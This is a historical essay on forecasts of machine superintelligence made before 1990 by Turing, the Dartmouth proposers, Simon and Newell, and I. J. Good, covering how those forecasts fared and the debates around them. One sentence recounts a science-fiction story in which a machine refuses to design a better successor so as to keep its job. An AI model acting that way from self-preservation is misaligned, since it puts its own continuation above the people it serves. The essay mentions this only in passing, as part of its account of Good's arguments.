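# Early AI pioneers' forecasts of machine superintelligence before 1990: why they failed and how they shaped research

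## What the early forecasts were about

Between the 1950s and the 1980s, several founders of computing and artificial intelligence (AI) expected machines to match or surpass human intelligence within a few decades, and some named specific years. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who wrote some of the first AI programs, published such forecasts, as did the statistician I. J. Good. Later writers have attributed similar forecasts to the AI researchers John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, sometimes without good evidence. The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider argued for a different kind of research, and his argument depended on how long intelligent machines would take to arrive. By 1990 nobody had built a machine that matched an adult's intelligence.

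Researchers now use "timeline" to mean a forecast of when machines will reach a stated level of ability. The early timelines had practical consequences because people used them in arguments about what computer scientists should study and what governments should fund. When expectations collapsed, funding and interest could also fall, in a slump called an AI winter.

### Four different claims

The phrase "superintelligence by 1990" combines at least four claims, and evidence for one may not support another.

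The narrowest claim was that a machine would win at chess. The game attracted early researchers because its rules determine who has won and a player needs to know nothing beyond the board. The National Research Council's *Developments in Artificial Intelligence* (1999) traced the origins of AI research to two 1950 papers on chess-playing computers by Claude Shannon, the Bell Laboratories mathematician who created information theory. Chess is nevertheless hard for a machine because the possibilities multiply. If every position allows thirty moves, looking two moves ahead means considering 900 lines of play, four moves ahead 810,000, and six moves ahead 729 million. This exponential growth, called the combinatorial explosion, affects most problems that get longer or larger, not only games. Early programmers responded with heuristic search, in which a program explores possible steps but uses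 rules of thumb to discard the unpromising ones. Newell and Simon's General Problem Solver, first run in 1957, relied on such rules, which the National Research Council described as efficient but fallible.

A machine that can do any job is a far larger promise. Many jobs need hands and eyes as well as reasoning, so a forecast about jobs is partly a forecast about robots, unless the forecaster excludes physical work. A machine might also be able to do a job but be too expensive to use.

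Other forecasts were about human-level machine intelligence, which means a machine that can do the full range of intellectual tasks an adult can do. This excludes bricklaying, which a forecast that machines will do any job would seem to include, but it covers many things nobody is paid to do, such as following a joke.

The claim that a machine will improve itself can mean simply that a program gets better at its task with practice. The stronger claim is that a machine will design machines better than itself, which will then do the same. In 1965, Good introduced two terms for discussing this stronger claim. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity, and an intelligence explosion is the runaway improvement he expected once such machines took over the design work.

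A forecaster could easily be right about chess and wrong about everything else. Critics later used the term "first-step fallacy" for the assumption that success on a simple case is the first step on a continuous path to the full goal. Whether a pioneer made that mistake depends on which of the four claims he gave a date for.

### Where the word "singularity" came from

People now often describe these forecasts as predictions of "the singularity", the point at which machines surpass people and change becomes unpredictable. The pioneers described parts of this idea in other words. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally, as 1/*x* does at *x* = 0.

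The word "singularity" entered this history through an obituary, *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958). Ulam recalled a conversation with his friend von Neumann, whose design for electronic computers became the standard one. They had discussed how the accelerating progress of technology and changes in human life seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as before. Ulam was paraphrasing, so it is unclear which of them chose the word. His sentence does not mention intelligent machines.

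Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, connected the word "singularity" with greater-than-human intelligence. In a 2001 interview, reproduced in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he recalled first using the term "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. The entry's earliest printed example is his piece in the January 1983 issue of the magazine *Omni*. Vinge wrote there that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that when they did, "human history will have reached a kind of singularity", as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole.

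Ten years later, Vinge (1993) developed the idea into a full essay, *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He quoted Ulam's recollection and Good's definition of the ultraintelligent machine. Von Neumann seemed to him to have been thinking of ordinary technical progress, whereas Vinge considered greater-than-human intelligence the essence of the singularity. He also had little doubt that if people could build a machine equal to themselves, they could build a better one shortly afterwards. That may be true, but it needs its own argument, because a date for human-level machines doesn't automatically give a date for superhuman ones.

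### Computing around 1960

Most of the forecasters were extrapolating from machines that few people had used. The IBM 7094, one of the biggest and fastest computers of the mid-1960s, cost about $3.5 million (Walden and Van Vleck, *The Compatible Time Sharing System (1961–1973)*, 2011). The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) got its large computers from IBM as gifts or at a discount, and in the early 1960s it could use its machine for one eight-hour shift a day. Some forty other New England colleges and universities shared the second shift, and IBM kept the third.

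Almost everyone used these machines through batch processing. A programmer wrote a program on paper, turned it into a deck of punched cards, handed in the deck and left. At MIT a smaller computer copied the decks onto magnetic tape. The large computer then read a job from the tape, ran it alone with the whole memory available, and wrote the results to another tape for printing. *A Moving Target* (Grudin, 2012), a history of how people have used computers, points out that only the operators worked hands-on with the computer, and that theirs was the lowest-paid of the computing jobs. The system kept an expensive machine busy but used up the programmer's time. *An Experimental Time-Sharing System* (Corbató, Daggett and Daley, 1962) reported that a single programming error usually took several hours, if not a full day, to eliminate.

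A few researchers had worked differently at MIT, using Whirlwind and the TX-0, experimental computers on which one person could type something and see the result. But only laboratories with generous military funding could afford to let one person occupy a whole computer while he thought.

Time-sharing was a way around this. McCarthy (1959) proposed it to the head of MIT's computing centre in *A Time Sharing Operator Program for our Projected IBM 709*, saying it would greatly cut the time needed to get a problem solved. Corbató's group worked out a version in the spring of 1961 and had it running by that November. A supervisor program stays in memory and runs each user's program for a short burst before moving on to the next. If each user gets a turn about every fifth of a second, each seems to have the computer to himself. When *n* people request work at once, each gets on average only 1/*n*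 of the machine's speed, but this hardly matters to someone looking for an error, who needs little computation per reply. The 1962 version served three people at typewriters while ordinary batch jobs ran in the background. Corbató and colleagues noticed that users who got used to quick answers soon found a delay of even a fraction of a minute exasperating.

In 1962 the US Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) set up the Information Processing Techniques Office (IPTO), with Licklider as its first director. He funded Project MAC at MIT, and the office later funded much of early AI. It therefore had a stake both in the hope that machines would think for themselves and in the hopes of interface research, the study of how people operate and communicate with computers, later called human-computer interaction (HCI). In 1960 Licklider had written about man-computer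 symbiosis, in which a person and a computer cooperate closely on one problem in real time. Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, wrote in 1962 about augmentation, which meant raising people's ability to solve problems rather than replacing them.

AI and interactive computing shared some supporters and were not hostile camps. Corbató recalled that McCarthy, a founder of AI, was also the most eloquent advocate of time-sharing at MIT. But money and talented people were limited, and how much effort the interface deserved depended partly on how soon a machine would no longer need a human partner.

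### Turing's fifty years

The best-known early forecast came before the field had a name. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) called the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with a game. In the original version, a man and a woman sit out of sight and answer typed questions from an interrogator, who tries to work out which is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part.

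Turing predicted that by about 2000, people would be able to program a computer to play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questions. Blind guessing would give 50 per cent. The machine therefore had to fool the interrogator at least 30 per cent of the time, which is much less than doing everything an adult can do.

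Turing also specified the storage capacity he had in mind, about 10⁹ bits, or roughly 125 megabytes. That was some six thousand times the capacity of the Manchester computer he was working with, which had about 165,000 bits. Even the standard IBM 7094 of the 1960s, with 32,000 words of 36 bits each, had only about 1.2 million bits in its main memory. Turing was expecting a very large improvement in equipment and, unlike many later forecasters, he stated how large.

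Turing's second prediction was that by the end of the century educated people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. This prediction concerns how people talk, so it could come true whatever the machines were doing. Turing knew that he was guessing. He argued that conjectures suggest useful lines of research and do no harm as long as everyone can tell them from proved facts.

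### One summer at Dartmouth

Five years later McCarthy, Minsky, Shannon and Nathaniel Rochester of IBM asked the Rockefeller Foundation to fund a summer workshop. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (1955) called for ten men to spend two months at Dartmouth College in 1956. The proposal was based on the conjecture that every feature of intelligence can in principle be described so precisely that a machine can simulate it. The group would try to find out how to make machines use language, form abstractions and concepts, solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves.

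The Dartmouth proposal forecast "a significant advance" on at least one of these problems if the right scientists spent a summer working on them together. This is more modest than the plan to solve AI in two months that people sometimes describe, though researchers who have since worked on language or abstraction may still find it optimistic. The proposal gives no date for a human-level machine.

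Two other passages in the Dartmouth proposal bear on the later forecasts. The proposal granted that the computers of 1955 might be too slow and too small to simulate many of the brain's higher functions, but it identified the main obstacle as "our inability to write programs taking full advantage of what we have". Someone who believes this can expect rapid progress without better machines, since a new idea for a program might come at any time. The proposal also recognised the combinatorial problem, noting that trying all possible answers in order is one way to solve a well-defined problem but is inefficient. The field therefore needed a theory of how large a calculation is, towards which the proposal offered only partial results.

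"A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence" (1955) discusses self-improvement only briefly. It says that a truly intelligent machine would probably improve itself in some way, and that some existing schemes for this deserved further study. It does not suggest that the process could run out of control. The Rockefeller Foundation's officers were sceptical of the proposal at first, according to the National Research Council, but they granted $7,500.

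### How to score a forecast

To judge an old forecast fairly, readers need to know who made it, in which text, what it predicted, by when, and whether anyone could check the result.

The first things to establish about a forecast are who made it and what it said, because predictions become exaggerated as people repeat them. The National Research Council noted that the bold visions of researchers at MIT and Carnegie turned into excessive claims as news of the work reached the public. A statement published under the forecaster's own name is strong evidence of what he expected, while a remark reported by a journalist or colleague is weaker evidence, especially if the supposed speaker denied it.

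The predicted event matters in comparing the four claims, because a date for machines mastering chess is not a date for their matching an adult's intelligence. The deadline matters too. A critic had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been saying things like "within thirty years" for thirty years. To avoid this "relative-time ambiguity", Vinge gave fixed years, writing that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

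A forecast can be hard to check even when everything else about it is clear. Some forecasts depend on a condition, such as enough money or a particular discovery, and can't be tested if the condition isn't met. Others give a probability. Someone who gives an event a 60 per cent chance of happening by 2000 expects to be wrong on such forecasts four times in ten, so one miss counts against him but doesn't refute him.

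Turing's forecast does well by this standard, whatever one thinks of the game. He published it himself, with a threshold and an approximate year, and its only loose terms are "about" fifty years and the "average" interrogator. The Dartmouth proposal has four named authors and a clear deadline, the end of one summer, but it doesn't define a significant advance, so a supporter and a critic could have watched the same two months and disagreed about whether the project had made one.

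## Simon and Newell's forecasts of 1957 and 1960

In 1957, Simon and Newell predicted that computers would reach four goals within ten years, including winning the world chess championship. In 1960 Simon went further and wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". Both forecasts appeared in print under their authors' names, so there is little doubt about who made them. People still disagree about what Simon meant in 1960, and his view of how the 1957 predictions turned out differed from almost everyone else's.

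### The talk in Pittsburgh

On 14 November 1957 Simon gave the banquet address at a meeting of the Operations Research Society of America. Operations research applies mathematics to practical decisions, such as factory scheduling. Simon and Newell published the address in 1958 as *Heuristic Problem Solving*. Only Simon had spoken, but both men took responsibility for the content, joking about Jacob's voice and Esau's hands in Genesis.

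Simon's talk was about problems his audience could not yet solve. He called a problem well structured if someone could state it explicitly in numbers and solve it with a known technique. Most executive decisions are ill structured. An executive drafting a sick-leave policy is working with words rather than numbers, and nobody knows how to measure the quality of an educational system. In a passage of the talk reprinted by the economics blog Conversable Economist (2020), Simon said that operations research had had more to do with the factory manager than with the vice-president. He thought heuristic programs were about to change this, and told the audience that "intuition, insight, and learning are no longer exclusive possessions of humans".

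He then made four predictions for the next ten years:

1. A digital computer would be the world's chess champion, "unless the rules bar it from competition".
2. A digital computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.
3. A digital computer would write music that critics accepted "as possessing considerable aesthetic value".
4. Most theories in psychology would be expressed as computer programs, or as "qualitative statements about the characteristics of computer programs".

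Immediately afterwards, Simon made a much bigger claim without giving a date. He said the world already had machines "that think, that learn, and that create", and that in "a visible future" they would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. This is the only part of the talk about human-level machine intelligence, and it is easily confused with the ten-year predictions. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early forecasts to their sources for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, found Simon's meaning unclear but thought he sounded optimistic about the next few decades. That is a fair guess at Simon's mood, but it doesn't provide a deadline for checking the claim.

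The mathematician Richard Bellman objected at once in a letter on "Heuristic Problem Solving" (Bellman, 1958). He offered forecasters a "Principle of Optimism", which was never to make negative predictions. He also thought it irresponsible to say that machines think, learn and create without explaining what those words meant when applied to machines. In their *Reply* (1958), Simon and Newell took his charges to be that their predictions were incorrect, irresponsible and sensationalist. They answered that they had not explained the words because they used them exactly as people do when talking about human behaviour.

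### What they had seen by then

Simon warned his audience that examples of successful heuristic programs were "still very few". He mentioned a program by O. G. Selfridge and G. P. Dinneen that had learned to distinguish printed letters. A manufacturer had a computer that designed small electric motors to customers' specifications. Another machine played "a pretty fair game of checkers", and several could play rudimentary chess. The example Simon knew best was the Logic Theorist, which he and Newell had written with J. C. Shaw, a programmer at the RAND Corporation, the US Air Force's think tank.

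Both men were interested in rules of thumb before they had a computer to try them on. Newell had studied under the mathematician George Pólya, whose book *How to Solve It* taught heuristic reasoning. *The Research of Allen Newell* (Laird and Rosenbloom, 1992) reports that he took every course Pólya gave. Simon had studied how managers make decisions and concluded that they look for an option that is good enough, because they can't examine every option to find the best.

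Simon and Newell had a design for the Logic Theorist by December 1955. In January, Simon told his students that he and Newell had "invented a thinking machine" over Christmas. Gigerenzer and Goldstein recount in *Herbert Simon on mind as computer* that the first trial used people instead of a computer, with Simon's wife, his children and several graduate students each acting as one subroutine. The actual program ran on RAND's Johnniac computer, and the Air Force paid for almost all of it.

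The program's task was to prove theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to build mathematics up from logic. Simon chose the book because he had it on his shelf. A proof in it begins with axioms, and each later line must follow from earlier ones by a permitted rule. Because of the combinatorial explosion, a program can find only the shortest proofs by deriving everything that follows from the axioms until the theorem appears.

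The Logic Theorist instead compared the statements it had with its goal and favored steps that reduced the difference. Suppose the goal is to prove "if *p* then *r*", and the program already has "if *p* then *q*". It can then look for "if *q* then *r*" and ignore everything unrelated to that statement. If the statement is already among its theorems, the proof is finished; otherwise, the statement becomes the new goal and the search continues. Such rules of thumb don't guarantee a proof. Simon told the interviewer in Stewart (1994), *Herbert A. Simon*, that the program found one only "when it was lucky", and that human logicians have no guarantee either.

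The Logic Theorist found proofs of theorems in *Principia*. Simon wrote to Russell in October 1956 that its solutions involved "genuine 'discovery'", and Russell answered that he wished he and Whitehead had known before they "wasted ten years doing it by hand". The sociologist Sherry Turkle quotes both letters in *Dangerous Thoughts . . . And Machines With Big Ideas* (1991), her review of Simon's memoir. Newell and Simon submitted a paper to the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* with the program as a co-author, but the journal turned it down. Whitehead and Russell had proved these theorems decades earlier, however, and Simon was now forecasting that a machine would find an important new one.

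### The General Problem Solver

The General Problem Solver, or GPS, applied the same idea to problems outside logic. It was very new when Simon spoke; Newell and Simon's *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (1958) is dated 30 December 1958, more than a year after the talk.

GPS works from a description of the present state, a description of the goal, and a set of tools, each of which reduces some kind of difference. Simon explained the procedure to Stewart with the problem of getting to the airport. The program first compares the present location with the airport and finds a difference of twenty miles. It then looks for a tool that reduces distance and picks a taxi. Tools have conditions, and a taxi can be used only once it has arrived. Getting a taxi therefore becomes a new, smaller goal with its own difference, and the tool for that is the telephone. Once the program reaches a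 tool whose conditions already hold, it uses that tool and works back up to the original goal. Here it makes the call, the taxi comes, and the taxi covers the twenty miles.

This is an efficient way to search, and the National Research Council credited GPS with solving an array of problems that people find hard. But somebody must first tell the program that taxis cover distance and telephones bring taxis, and describe the goal precisely enough for a machine to measure how far away it is. Describing the goal is easy for a logic puzzle, but for the vice-president's problems, which were the subject of the talk, it may be most of the work of solving them.

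Their evidence was weakest in chess. Newell, Shaw and Simon were developing a chess program that took more than an hour per move on the Johnniac computer, according to the programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's. Simon later conceded that it had played badly and had lost to a ten-year-old, though "a pretty bright one". Hans Berliner, a strong player who later wrote chess programs at Simon's university, had read the articles about the program. In a memoir that appears in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon*, he recalled that the forecast made him laugh because he saw nothing in the program resembling even master-level play.

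### How the four predictions turned out

The ten years ran out in November 1967, when the world chess champion was still human. The first computer to seriously challenge a champion was Deep Blue, which IBM built for the purpose. In February 1996 it won the first game of a match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but lost the match by four games to two, as Horgan reports in *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move*. Deep Blue won the six-game rematch on 11 May 1997, the date Hoekenga gives in *Mind over Machine*, about forty years after the talk.

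Some people thought even this was too generous. In a mailing-list post that October, *Re: Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, Crocker (1997) argued that Deep Blue would probably not have got through the preliminary rounds of a real championship, since IBM had written it specifically to beat Kasparov. The match was also not for the title. These objections might move the date by a few years, but they hardly matter to the forecast, which had failed long before. Computers now play better chess than people.

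Deep Blue's method is harder to reconcile with what Simon believed in 1957. He had expected programmers to work out the rules of thumb that grandmasters use and give them to a machine. Joe Hoane, one of Deep Blue's programmers, said the machine won by "sheer speed of calculation" and was "not an artificial intelligence project in any way". Gigerenzer and Goldstein conclude that Simon had predicted the win but not how it would happen. The prediction did not specify a method, so the match counts as a late fulfilment, but it gives little support to the theory behind the prediction.

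No theorem from before 1968 is a good candidate for the one Simon and Newell forecast. They had said a computer would "discover and prove" it, so on a strict reading the machine has to come up with the statement as well as the proof. The best-known later candidate is the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with a computer that checked well over a thousand cases. The theorem is important, but a student had guessed it in 1852, and Appel and Haken designed the proof. EQP, a program run by William McCune of Argonne National Laboratory, has a better claim to having found its own proof. In 1996 it settled the Robbins problem, a question in algebra that had been open since the 1930s. But Herbert Robbins had posed the question, and few mathematicians outside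 the specialty would call the answer important. Neither result fulfils the forecast, and both came well after 1968.

The prediction about music has the strongest case for having come true on time. Lejaren Hiller and Leonard Isaacson used the University of Illinois's ILLIAC computer to produce the *Illiac Suite*, and a *Computer Cantata* followed. Simon told Stewart that he had played records of these pieces to several professional musicians without saying what they were. The musicians found the music aesthetically interesting, he said, "so that passed my test".

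The published prediction required critics to accept that the music had "considerable aesthetic value", whereas Simon had asked musicians he had chosen himself whether the pieces were interesting. In the 1957 talk, just before making his predictions, Simon had also mentioned that the ILLIAC was composing music and that a competent judge had found the result "aesthetically interesting". If being interesting to a competent judge was enough, the prediction had come true before he made it. It was a forecast only if "critics" and "considerable" set a higher standard, and Simon offered no evidence that any machine had met that standard by 1967.

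The psychology prediction assumed that a program can be a theory. In *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) wanted a theory that would predict how a person performs on a given task and explain what processes the person uses. A program has to spell out every step, so a psychologist can run it and compare its steps with those of someone solving the same problem. Simon's group asked people to think aloud as they worked and judged its programs against the transcripts.

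Few psychologists took this up within ten years. Gigerenzer and Goldstein found few papers on computer simulation in the 1960s annual reports of Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies, even though one of its founders favoured the new approach. The centre's computer ran for an average of 83 hours a week in 1965–66, but 56 of those hours were spent on debugging and maintenance. Simon admitted that even in his own psychology department, most of his colleagues "did not become believers". The view of thinking as information processing spread widely from the late 1970s, once psychologists had become used to having small computers in their laboratories.

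So the best date for this prediction is around 1980, and even that depends on how one reads the wording. "Qualitative statements about the characteristics of computer programs" could cover almost any theory that describes the mind as processing information, but "most theories in psychology" includes theories of personality and social life that have nothing to do with programs. Gigerenzer and Goldstein count the prediction as unfulfilled, and Grudin (2009), in *AI and HCI*, calls it a "profound error". Simon was willing to quibble only about the word "most". But the forecast depended on that word, because he and Newell already had one psychological theory written as a program when he gave the talk.

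### "Any work that a man can do"

Simon's 1960 sentence is more famous than any of the four predictions and sounds far bolder. Writers often date it to 1965, when he reprinted it in a book on automation, but he wrote it in 1960, so its twenty-year forecast ran to 1980. He was asking what jobs people would have by then. Muehlhauser quotes the whole passage, which depends on the economic idea of comparative advantage.

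Comparative advantage explains why it can make sense to keep giving a person work that a machine does better. Suppose that in an hour a machine can check 100 invoices or settle two complaints, while a clerk can check ten invoices or settle one complaint. The machine is better at both tasks, but it could check 50 invoices in the time it takes to settle a complaint, while the clerk could check only ten. If the office has one complaint and gives it to the clerk, the machine can check 100 invoices in the hour. If the machine settles the complaint instead, only 60 invoices get checked, 50 by the machine in the remaining half-hour and ten by the clerk.

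Simon applied this reasoning to 1980. He predicted that machines would be technologically able to do any work a man could do, but that people would keep their greatest comparative economic advantage in jobs in rough and irregular surroundings, such as some manual work and driving earth-moving equipment. They would also keep some face-to-face customer services and "some kinds of nonprogrammed problem solving", meaning work on problems for which an organisation has no routine. He expected people to do somewhat less of an organisation's daily work and somewhat more maintenance of the system that did it.

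On the strong reading, Simon was forecasting that machines would be able to do everything people do, including physical work, by 1980. Grudin reads the sentence this way. He quotes it without the rest of the passage, alongside Turing's and Good's remarks about machines that rival people. On the milder reading, Simon was forecasting how far automation would go, and used "any work" loosely in a discussion of jobs. Muehlhauser leans towards the milder reading. He doubts that Simon had human-level machine intelligence in mind, given how many areas Simon left to people.

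The list of jobs is weaker evidence for the milder reading than it first appears. As the clerk's case shows, comparative advantage leaves people with work even when machines are better at everything, so Simon could consistently have believed both that machines would be able to do any job and that people would still have plenty of work. His contrast between "technologically" and "economically" suggests he believed both. He also referred back to an earlier argument for the technical claim, so he is unlikely to have made it carelessly. There is some outside evidence too, since Minsky wrote in 1961 that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime", and that he believed Simon and his colleagues agreed.

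The jobs Simon left to people do support the milder reading, because most of them were hard for machines in absolute terms. A machine that could drive an excavator over rough ground as well as a person would not obviously be more useful elsewhere. In 1957 Simon had said that heuristic programs were learning to solve unprogrammed problems, but by 1960 he seems to have expected progress there to be uneven.

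Simon's technical claim was false in 1980 by a wide margin, but his forecast about jobs, which is lost when only the famous sentence is quoted, was roughly right. In 1980 people still drove earth-moving equipment and served customers, and many more people looked after computers than in 1960.

### Simon's defence of his record

Simon never really conceded. According to Turkle, he barely acknowledged four decades of controversy over AI in his memoir, *Models of My Life* (1991), and attributed most of it to romantic resistance from people who wanted to keep "a deep mystery" at the core of man. Asked about chess in a short interview printed with her review, he stood by his prediction and conceded only that the time frame had been "a bit short".

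Simon went into more detail with Stewart in 1994. When Stewart brought up the rosy predictions of AI researchers, Simon replied "Starting with mine" and claimed that all of the 1957 predictions except chess had come true within the ten years. He didn't mention the 1960 sentence. He also remembered the 1957 predictions slightly differently. In his version, the music had only to be "of aesthetic interest", and the computer had to prove a "significant" theorem but didn't have to discover it, nor did the theorem have to be new. He named no theorem. He also forgot a phrase that would have helped his case, which allowed for "qualitative statements" about programs in psychology.

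In 1994 Simon admitted that he had been wrong about chess "by a factor of four", and said it would take forty years instead of ten. This was an excellent forecast, since Deep Blue won in 1997, forty years after the talk. But it was much easier to make in 1994, when the best chess computer already examined 50 million positions before each move. Simon excused the original error by saying he had expected a huge increase in effort on computer chess, which never came. However, the only condition in the published prediction concerned the rules of the competition. More effort in the 1960s might have produced better programs, but probably not the computing speed Deep Blue used to win, which depended on decades of improvement in hardware.

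Simon remained unapologetic after Deep Blue's victory. In September 1998, the philosopher William Rapaport emailed him to ask where he had published the chess prediction. Simon gave the reference and called all four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology". He said he would make them again in the same position, for the same reasons, and added, "(Some people never seem to learn.)" The exchange is preserved as Rapaport and Simon (1998), *citation needed for your prediction about chess*.

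Berliner remembered that in conversation Simon would defend such predictions differently, saying that science needs them because they galvanise a field towards important goals. He would cite Leonardo da Vinci's drawings of human flight as an example. By this reasoning, a forecast might be worth making even if it proved wrong. Turing had also thought conjectures useful, but only if everyone could tell them from proved facts, whereas Simon had told his audience that thinking machines already existed.

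It is unclear whether the chess prediction motivated anybody. Berliner, who misremembered it as part of a presidential address in 1956, wrote that a strong program from MIT encouraged him to try writing his own. But Simon then invited him to Carnegie Mellon, where he became a graduate student in 1969. Simon had hired George Baylor, a student chess player, to work on chess programs in about 1960. Baylor recalled that Simon would have liked him to stay with chess because Simon was "stuck with his prediction". In the mid-1980s Feng-hsiung Hsu, another Carnegie Mellon student, designed Deep Thought, the machine that IBM's team developed into Deep Blue.

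## I. J. Good's dates for an intelligence explosion

Between 1959 and 1970, I. J. Good published four forecasts of when a machine would design its own successors and leave people far behind, whereas Simon and Newell had put dates on particular tasks. Good was a British statistician who had broken codes alongside Turing during the Second World War. Turing had a similar idea, remarking in 1951 that once machine thinking had started "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers" (quoted in Muehlhauser 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). Good added a particular mechanism and, unusually, a timetable.

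### From one machine to the next

Good first described the mechanism at the end of a lecture on artificial neurons that he gave at an IBM laboratory in December 1958. In the printed version, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), he supposed that somebody had designed a good enough machine for perhaps $100 million. Its owners could use it to design a better one, and an "explosion" would follow. Machines would take over all the problems of science and technology, and people would no longer need to work.

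The famous version of Good's argument is a single paragraph in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). An ultraintelligent machine by definition outdoes any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design better machines than people can. Good left the next step implicit. People will have designed the first ultraintelligent machine, so it should be able to design something better than itself, and its successor should be able to do the same. He wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell us how to control it. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers credits Good with the basic argument for what people now call the singularity.

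Good's "unquestionably" is too strong, because his argument needs several premises that he didn't defend. His definition compares the machine with any one person, but a large team with its own computers would presumably have built it, and a machine better than the cleverest engineer may still be worse than that team and its computers together. Good himself expected people and machines working closely together to produce the best intellectual work until such a machine existed.

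The argument also assumes that the returns to design effort don't diminish. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* recasts Good's paragraph as a question about how fast a mind's intelligence grows when it uses that intelligence to improve itself. If each machine designs a successor that is 50 per cent better by some measure, then after ten generations the machines are about 58 times as good as the first. But if the gains halve each time, from 50 per cent to 25 to 12.5 and so on, the machines never get past about 2.4 times the starting level, even though each one still designs a better one, as Good said. Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine doesn't determine which of these would happen.

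Even if each machine improves steadily on the last, an intelligence explosion happens only if the generations come quickly. Building a successor may require new components, a factory and months of testing, and cleverer design doesn't necessarily speed up all of these.

Good answered two objections. Vivian Bowden, a British computing expert, had said on television in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, since it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical, but thought it "fairly probable" that a machine costing twice as much could be ultraintelligent. He gave no calculation to support that figure. The other objection came from a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job. Good replied that the machine could instead improve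 itself gradually by acquiring new equipment.

In the IBM lecture he had also argued that the world would pass quickly from having no very good machines to having many exceedingly good ones, because no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was near a "critical size". This prediction turned out to be wrong. By 1986, as Muehlhauser notes, a program that configured computer orders was saving the Digital Equipment Corporation an estimated $40 million a year, though it was far from having general intelligence.

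### Radio links and cell assemblies

Most of the 1965 paper is about the brain. Good did not give a design for the first ultraintelligent machine, but he believed it would probably contain a vast artificial neural network, a web of simple units modelled on nerve cells. It would also use an ordinary computer and a large information-retrieval system.

Good wanted a network because recall is difficult. A vocabulary of 30,000 words contains about 450 million pairs. To find the word most closely associated with several others, a conventional computer would have to keep a list of associates for each word and compare long lists item by item. The brain's signals are too slow for that, so Good inferred that it searches mostly in parallel. He expected computers to gain perhaps a million-fold advantage in pulse speed, but the human cortex, by his figures, had five billion neurons working at once. He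 therefore thought the machine would probably have to be "ultraparallel", with millions of units operating together. To connect them, he suggested giving many of the units tiny short-range radio transmitters and receivers. Neighbouring units would be connected if they used the same or nearby frequencies, and more accurate tuning would strengthen the connection.

Good adapted the organisation of the network from a theory by the psychologist Donald Hebb. Hebb had proposed that the brain works with cell assemblies, large groups of neurons that become active together for up to about half a second. Good assumed that an active assembly suppresses activity in the rest of the cortex and corresponds roughly to one conscious item, such as a word. He added subassemblies, smaller and more tightly connected groups of neurons. When an assembly tires and breaks up, some of its subassemblies stay active,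 typically for about ten seconds. Together with sensory input, they determine which assembly becomes active next.

Good illustrated this with people who can recite hundreds of digits of pi. Suppose the brain has one assembly for each digit from 0 to 9. The current digit can't determine the next one, since in 3.14159 a 1 comes before both a 4 and a 5. But the last six digits usually can. For example, 415926 is followed by 5. Each of those six digits leaves some subassemblies active, and the activity from earlier digits has faded more, so the remaining activity identifies both the digits and their order.

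Good also used subassemblies to explain meaning. In his account, two words are associated if their assemblies share subassemblies, and the meaning of a sentence lies in the subassemblies it leaves active. Nobody would have to program the subassemblies in. A connection would have a small chance of strengthening whenever it contributed to successful activity, and a small chance of weakening if it went unused. An instructor would teach the machine with reward and punishment, much as one teaches a child. Good thought this would be easier if the machine had eyes and artificial limbs.

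Grudin puts Good among the mathematicians who mistook intelligence for the application of exact rules to symbols, and says as evidence that Good regarded a shuffled form of chess as a first step towards an ultraintelligent machine. Good actually wrote that chess programs shed light on AI without being too hard to write, and that shuffling the back row, which gives 1,440 essentially different starting positions, would stop a program winning with memorised openings. The rest of Good's paper fits Grudin's description badly. Good wanted a machine to recognise a cow from enough probable features, perhaps none of them essential. He also thought a baby's ability to get to know the world was more remarkable than anything it learns later, so he expected most of the struggle to be building a machine with the intelligence of an ape.

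Today's leading AI systems use very large artificial neural networks, though not the radios Good proposed. Good had the right general idea, but he could not tell from it how long the work would take. He admitted that nobody knew which features of the cortex mattered or what values to give them, and that without better theory the amount of experiment needed "might be prohibitive". He wrote that the machine would not reach the drawing board "until many people have talked big, and others have built small".

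### Four forecasts in eleven years

In the IBM lecture, Good guessed that a "really useful" artificial brain would take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2". That gives a range of a little over 13 to 30 years, or about 1972 to 1989, with 1979 as his central estimate. He had weighed the huge number of neurons in the cortex against the prospect of small, cheap and very fast electronic parts. He also thought engineers could improve designs intelligently, whereas evolution had been blind and wasteful.

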